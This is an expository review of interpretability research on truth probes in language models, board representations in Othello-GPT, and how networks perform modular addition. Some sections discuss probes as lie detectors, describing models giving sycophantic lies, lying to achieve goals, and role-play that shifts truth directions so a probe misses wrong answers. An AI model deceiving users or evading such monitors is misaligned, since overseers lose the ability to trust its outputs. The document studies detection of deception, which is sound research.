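Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question, and one of them must be. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and save the model's activations for both. Across many questions, they subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do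 the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then fit a linear probe that gives p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. The probe has to minimise this loss, averaged over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For the question about cats, some possible outputs give these losses:

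| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so the top row gives 0.85, or "Yes". The bottom row has the same loss but gives the answer that cats are not mammals. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also describe how to decide, in principle, without labels.

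Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have known more than its answers showed, but they observed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on its behaviour, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. They did not test a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

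Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled data with a simpler probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

If the true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones (0, 1), then w = (2, 0), and the second number has no effect. Marks and Tegmark report that this method identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. They also report that shifting activations along the direction could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is the only one of the three methods whose original evidence included such an intervention. Marks and Tegmark conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of a statement linearly.

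The separation of true from false statements comes from training rather than from the probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B random weights. Four kinds of probe trained on its activations had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why training might produce this separation. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a model that tracks whether the text has been accurate so far can better predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on data with this pattern first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

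### Probes that failed on "not"

If a probe detects truth, adding "not" to a sentence should reverse the probe's classification. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann took the kind of probe Azaria and Mitchell had used and tested it on negated versions of its training statements, and it failed to generalise.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to tell true statements from false ones, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They still separated true statements from false ones, but scored the false ones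 as more likely to be true.

Bürger and colleagues had proposed an explanation in 2024. In their account, activations carry two relevant directions, one for truth and another that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. In a simplified version, each statement has two coordinates:

| Statement | Truth | Depends on negation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
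| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

The two columns match on the first two statements, so a probe trained only on those could learn either one. If it learns the right-hand column, it will classify every sentence without "not" correctly and every sentence with "not" incorrectly. That column can naturally be read as recording whether the city and the country go together, regardless of what the sentence says about them. Training on all four statements solves the problem, because only the "Truth" column then fits the labels.

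Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the other, and probes trained there on sentences without "not" also worked on sentences with it. So the model seems to represent first whether the two places belong together and then what the whole sentence means. Haller and colleagues found that new nonlinear probes trained on negated statements did as well as the original ones. The fault Levinstein and Herrmann had found was therefore in particular probes, and the model did carry the information. The probes' accuracy on the kind of sentence they were trained on had not revealed this fault.

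### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not favour knowledge over any other yes-or-no property of a question. One such property, unrelated to truth, is whether the question has an even number of letters. Let e be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = e and p⁻ = 1 − e. The first term of the loss is then [e − (1 − (1 − e))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either e or 1 − e is 0. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, even though its output depends only on the number of letters in the question.

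The proof shows only that such a probe could exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the property, and training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds, mainly in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. With ordinary prompts, CCS could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, the probe instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly.

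In a more realistic version, each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probe learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. This resembles the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the answer at the end of the prompt. A third experiment removed that shortcut by never stating Alice's answer to the question at hand. The model had to name the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, while on other topics they did fairly well.

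*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the assumption behind these failures. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the final word, and CCS then depends on knowledge being the next most prominent. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy, about a point less than with CCS, when they ignored logical consistency and took the direction along which the paired activations differed most. The contrast between "Yes" and "No" texts probably accounted for most of CCS's accuracy.

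Burns argued in 2022 that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, in which case researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs will be roughly consistent. They also see a problem with probes trained on labelled statements, since researchers can label what they themselves believe to be true, but nobody has a procedure for labelling what the model knows.

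### New subjects, harder statements and lies that please the user

If a truth direction is general, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: statements true by definition, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within a work of fiction, and descriptions of right and wrong conduct. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, even though "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" has little in common with a statement about the boiling point of water. Because the probe also gives high scores to statements that are true only within a story, a high score need not mean that the model treats a statement as true of the real world.

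The same probes failed on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. For one of them, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a sycophantic lie. These switches may not have been lies, though. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics gives a different answer, the model may have good reason to change its estimate, and a truth probe should then not flag the new answer as a lie.

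In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements as the lies. A probe for literal truth should get these labels backwards and score near 0, and a probe for doing what the user expects should score near 1. The actual score was not close to either value.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one of them. They then removed one direction after another, retraining the probe each time. The first several directions all worked across every dataset, and after removing these, they also found directions that worked for only one. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that a probe trained on a single dataset picks up a mixture of the two. This model therefore has no unique truth direction. Two directions that look different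 may also pick out the same property. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, so two probes can point in different directions and still classify the same statements alike. A similarity measure that takes this into account explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the usual measure.

A direction that classifies every dataset may still not be a quantity the model uses. Ying and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measuring the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one dataset raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects were small and mostly changed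 the model's confidence, not its answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model says. This makes it harder to read the interventions by Marks and Tegmark as evidence of one truth signal behind all of a model's answers.

Probes also generalize poorly from simple statements to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which require the model to count as well as recall. Probes trained on single facts did poorly on these. Even a probe trained on similar sentences with two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city sentences, while one trained on the five-city sentences reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about whether the longer sentences were true, but along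 a different direction. In arithmetic, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

Poulis and colleagues also found that when they asked the model whether a statement was correct, the probe directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those they found when they just presented the statement. Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating the truth of its input, and a model that merely reads a sentence may not be doing so.

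### Typos, translations and larger models

Haller and colleagues tested whether the signal persists when a statement keeps its meaning but looks less like ordinary text. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. To tell whether failures came from the probe or from the activations, they trained new probes on the altered statements, more than 2,000 probes in all across ten models. They measured how unusual the text was by its perplexity, which is high when the words are hard for a model to predict.

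AUROC fell as perplexity rose, for every kind of probe tested. Translation lowered AUROC more than its perplexity would predict. The decline was just as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Larger models were not less affected, and the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline, with a slope of −1.53 on the paper's standardised scale. Google's Gemma 3 4B was almost flat at −0.07.

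Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle, but some of the alterations may have destroyed information that any reader would need. A typo in a city's name can make the city hard to identify, and machine translation makes mistakes. Asking the model directly also worked less well on altered statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, on the simple true-or-false statements, the slope was −0.64 for direct questioning, compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes, so the probes were slightly more robust than the model's own answers. In larger Llama models, however, direct questioning became slightly more robust, while the nonlinear probe became much less robust. At least in the largest model, then, a weak probe result may reflect the limits of the probe more than the limits of what the model can recognise.

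### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The most serious challenge to a fixed truth direction comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question with both possible answers in turn, and trained a linear probe to tell the factual answer from the other. They then subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. This margin is positive when the right answer scores higher and negative when the order is reversed.

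Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few questions with reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. This probe had evidently learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, which required it to identify the factually correct answer in both.

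The new probe still flipped in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if the chatbot's lines were its own. In one, a published exchange, a different chatbot discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, a script the researchers had a language model write, a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declared itself a god. On general science questions the margin stayed roughly the same, and Gemma still answered 95% of them correctly. On questions about the topic of conversation, the margin reversed. Gemma's accuracy on the questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%. A conversation that Gemma took part in had a similar effect. When two characters argued over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with whichever one Gemma was playing. Science fiction stories clearly labelled as fiction changed the margin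 much less. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change.

CCS did no better. It usually beat chance when there was no earlier conversation. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and it sometimes failed on general questions too. In separate experiments, steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

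Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role and has not changed what it believes. The explanation by Ravfogel and colleagues also suggests this. If a model learns to separate true from false because this helps it predict the rest of a text, then tracking what the current speaker will treat as true should help it too. In most text, what the speaker treats as true is true, since most speakers say that Paris is in France. In the chakras conversation, the speaker treats false claims as true, and the direction seems to follow the speaker. A lie detector built on this direction would not have flagged the model's wrong answers, because the probe went wrong along with them.

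### What an accurate truth probe supports

Suppose a probe separates true statements about cities from false ones with an AUROC of 0.99, and does far worse on the same network with random weights. A researcher can then say that the trained model's activations, at this layer and with this kind of prompt, carry information that distinguishes statements people labelled true from those they labelled false. If the probe also works on negated statements and on subjects absent from its training data, that rules out some simpler explanations, such as the probe relying on which words tend to appear together. Where the probe fails, a newly trained one may still find the information, as with the lists of cities.

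The score alone does not show that the model takes the statements to be true. The probe could instead be detecting, for example, whether people generally say them, whether they hold in the story the model is reading, or whether the character it is playing would assert them. In the experiments with Alice and the chakras, researchers set up cases where two of these properties differed, and the probes often followed the wrong one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers who study mental representation face a similar question about what makes an internal state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. When such a state should be called a belief is a further question.

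To rule out the human simulator, researchers would need statements that people often misjudge, that the model could judge correctly, and whose truth someone has established independently. Farquhar and colleagues came close with questions based on popular misconceptions. CCS did poorly with the standard prompt and better when the prompt said to take each question literally. It is unclear which prompt, if either, brought out what the model knew.

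To be useful for monitoring, a probe must catch a model's false statements that questioning would miss. Success on past examples supports using the probe in similar situations. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on plain statements transferred to several existing tests in which models lie to achieve a goal. But they missed the sycophantic answers until the training data included some, and developers cannot include examples of a kind of deception that nobody has thought of yet.

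## The state of a board: a model trained on Othello moves

A truth probe is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a language model takes to be true. Board games avoid this problem. A short program can work out what is on every square after every move from the list of moves in an Othello game, so researchers can compare anything they read from a network with the actual board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on only such lists. It never received a board or the rules, and it had to learn even which squares are neighbours. If researchers find a board in its activations, the network must have reconstructed it from the moves.

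### One move on the board

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board with eight rows, A to H, and eight columns, 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white ones on D5 and E4. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose Black, who moves first, plays C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. The middle of the board now looks like this, with White's three legal moves marked:

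| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | legal | black | legal |
| **D** | black | black | empty |
| **E** | white | black | legal |

The model's only input at this point is the token "C5". To predict that White may play C6, it has to take into account that D5 is now black, which is not stated in the input.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move in 20 million games made up of random legal moves. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. They then trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorised games could not explain.

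For each square, the researchers trained probes to predict from the residual stream whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not far below their 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry about nonlinear probes, that the probe rather than the model had computed the board. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this. But the trained network might have computed only part of the board, with the probe computing the rest.

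High accuracy also means less than it seems to, because most of a board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing the probes with a predictor that places each disc but never flips any. If White answers C5 with C4, this predictor is wrong only about D4 and D5, so it gets 62 of the 64 squares right. The comparison becomes more demanding later in the game, when many discs have changed colour.

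### Changing one disc

To find out whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, decided what it should contain instead, and adjusted the activation x at the last move until the probe reported the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers made the edit at several successive layers because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

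Suppose the edit turns D5 white in the example. C6 is no longer legal, because a white disc there would trap no black discs. B5, D3 and F5 become legal, and C4 and E6 stay legal. The edited board has three black discs and two white. No real game could produce this position, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. If the edited model gives the highest probabilities to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, its predictions cannot come from a memorised position in its training data.

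Li and colleagues scored each edit by taking as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counting the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. If the altered board had five legal moves, a model unaffected by the edit might still predict C4, C6 and E6, along with two squares that are illegal on both boards. That would count as six errors, because three of the predictions would be illegal and three legal moves would be missing. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions that legal play could reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 that it could not.

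This is much stronger evidence of use than the small effects Ying and colleagues got by steering along truth directions. The altered board determines exactly which moves are legal, and the model's predictions matched those moves almost perfectly.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. They trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy at the best layer was 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for linear probes trained on colours and 61.8% for always guessing the most common colour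 for that square at that point in the game.

The example shows how the two labellings come apart. After C5, White plays C4, which turns D4 white.

| Square | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |
| D5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| E4 | white, "mine" | white, "yours" |
| E5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |

Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose a linear probe computes am + bt + c, and its score must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs have m and t both 1 or both −1, so a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be positive. Adding them gives c > 0. For white discs, a − b + c and −a + b + c must both be negative, which gives c < 0. These results contradict each other, so no linear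 probe can recover the colour from m and t, even if the activations clearly encode both. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, and Li and colleagues' probes probably did this, converting the board state the model had computed into colours.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could make an edit by adding a single vector at each layer, for instance along the "mine" direction for D5. Edits that changed a disc's colour left an average of 0.10 errors, and edits that removed a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's, which suggests how the model could compute these labels.

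The first linear probes showed only that colours could not be read off linearly, which was weak evidence about whether the model represented the board in some other linear form. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. In Othello, the better labels are obvious in hindsight because the rules are the same for both players. When a probe fails on a language model, the researcher usually can't tell whether the information is missing or the labels are wrong.

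In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't keep track of the board as a person would, by updating it after every move. That would take one layer per move, up to 60, and the model has eight. It has to work out the board largely in parallel.

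Researchers who analysed the model in 2024 concluded that it works out the state of the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is correct when the new disc traps B4 and C4 against D4, but when there is no disc of the player's colour at the end of the line, later layers have to correct the mistake. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes other work that found neurons, mostly in layers 5 and 6, that detect the conditions that make moves legal. For example, such a neuron might promote C6 when D5 is "yours" and E4 is "mine".

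Some researchers contrast this "bag of heuristics" with a world model, and have drawn the same contrast for arithmetic in language models. The local rules are evidence against the idea that the model learned one compact procedure for flipping discs. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that it represents the board, since together they produce a board state that is nearly always correct and that later layers use. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs many small local checks.

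The model also has ways to find legal moves besides using its internal board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the internal board still worked in this half of the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them, so the model seems to combine several methods.

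It is less certain whether the model has also learned the rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as having an internal model of both the rules and the board. Cao and colleagues measured the probability of an illegal move when moves are sampled from the model's predicted probabilities. This probability rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58, compared with 0.01% for the model's single most likely move. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move had broken. A score that needed no labels, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing these activations changes the model's moves.

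### Two ways to the same position

Predicting legal moves can be poor evidence that a model keeps track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

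They proposed two stricter tests. The first, compression, uses different histories that lead to the same state. In Othello, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce the same board, so a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. The second, distinction, uses histories that lead to different states. After C5 alone and after D6 alone, White has the same three legal moves, C4, C6 and E6, although the boards differ. Telling these boards apart therefore requires a test that looks at least two moves ahead. For example, C6 followed by D6 is legal after C5 but not after D6, because D6 is already occupied.

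Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the Othello models from Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They also trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. They then replaced some of each model's choices with other legal ones and checked whether it could still finish the game or route without an illegal move. A score of 1 is perfect.

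| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 1% of choices replaced | Valid with 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The taxi models nearly always predicted a possible turn, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-route model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors did not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a far more accurate map.

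The compression test is strict. It samples 30 long continuations that the model allows after one history, and it records a failure if the model gives even one move in them too low a probability after the other history. The model trained on random routes scored perfectly when the continuations were only one turn long. Still, the models with the lowest scores on the full test were also the worst at handling detours.

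The best-known version of Othello-GPT, trained on random games, passed every test, which supports the claim that its board is coherent. The championship model did not, even though nonlinear probes had recovered the board from it with an error rate of 9.4%, far better than from an untrained network. A readable board is therefore not necessarily coherent. The championship model was trained on only about 112,000 games, so its failure may be due as much to the small amount of data as to the kind of play. Coherence also matters to philosophers who hold that a state represents a board by sharing its structure. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, counts map-like representations among "generalized propositional attitudes" because they can be true or false.

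### New games, new tasks and planets

A general model of Othello should be useful for more than predicting the next move in ordinary games. The edits to unreachable positions go somewhat beyond the training data. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) went further by training transformers on several Othello variants with different rules. Probes trained on one variant could be used to edit the board in another nearly as well as that variant's own probes, so the models had learned a representation shared across the games.

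Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models use the board to learn something new, and got a less favourable result. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained models on a small sample. A model that extrapolates from the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On this test, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and one that started from random weights scored 0.708, so learning the game had not helped.

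When these researchers trained models to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the right legal moves. Confusing the positions after C5 and D6 would be an error of this kind, and a reasonable one for a model that had previously only had to predict legal moves. The result may not carry over fully to the original Othello-GPT, because the top predictions of the models in this study were legal only about 90% of the time. Training a model to output boards also changes its weights, so wrong boards may partly reflect how the model learns and not only what it had stored.

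In the same study's main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found that the model's predictions fitted a different, nonsensical law in each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the predicted force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

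*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to the input format. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens represented neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, in a simpler setting with one planet and a fixed gravitational strength, and varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

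So the first model did have a world model, but one that described the orbit as a geometrical curve, as Kepler had, instead of computing forces, as Newton did. A researcher who had probed only for forces would have underrated it, much as researchers underrated Othello-GPT when they first used linear probes. This evidence comes only from probes, not interventions. Liu and colleagues also found that the models with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate prediction did not favor Newton's account.

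## A skill: how models add

A transformer can predict a planet's orbit by fitting an ellipse or by computing forces, and its predictions alone may not reveal which. Addition is a good task for studying differences in method, because every problem has one right answer and researchers can test all pairs of small numbers. A model that completes "36+59=" with "95" may have memorised the sum, may carry the one as children learn to, or may use a method that no textbook describes.

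### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. They concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles.

On the clock face each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents a position by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. Two identities from school trigonometry turn these into the coordinates of the sum:

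cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, and with 113 numbers the runner-up would score 0.998. Using a second circle with a different step size and adding up the scores makes the gap much wider:

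| Candidate | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five circles. A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Accuracy did not change when Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas. Predictions improved when they removed everything from the output scores except the five circles' components. Removing the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the sum made the network worse than uniform guessing. Few claims about a network's internals have passed such strict tests both of keeping only the proposed components and of removing them.

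### Perfect scores from different procedures

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the procedure above the Clock and reported a second one, the Pizza, in networks whose attention weighted all positions equally. Both kinds of network had perfect accuracy.

The Pizza averages the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. Neurons then double the angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This suits an MLP, which can easily compute absolute values, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs together.

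Averaging cannot distinguish between sums when the inputs are opposite each other on a circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested the networks with only some of their circles. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The Clock network got every answer right with three circles, and with one its accuracy did not depend on the distance. Knowing the procedure let the researchers predict which problems a damaged network would fail, and they could not have predicted this from the intact networks' perfect scores.

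Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. They re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped all the first-layer neurons that worked with the same circle, and analysed the inputs to each group. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, these inputs formed a flat disc, as they would if the network had added the two points together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. On either account the network ends up with the angle of the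 sum, and the dispute is about how it gets there. Most of the checks by Nanda and colleagues concern the later stage, when the network has that angle.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and argue that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, two remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right one. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to programs that run the same search algorithm but store their data differently. Whether two networks have learned the same procedure thus depends partly on how much detail the description includes.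 A description that is too abstract would leave out the differences that determine which problems a damaged network gets wrong.

A network can also look more complicated than it is. Earlier researchers found no small set of circles in networks trained on modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which they arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Analyzing the network with the numbers in this order again reveals only a few circles. The earlier researchers had made much the same mistake as those who first used linear probes on Othello-GPT and looked for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours".

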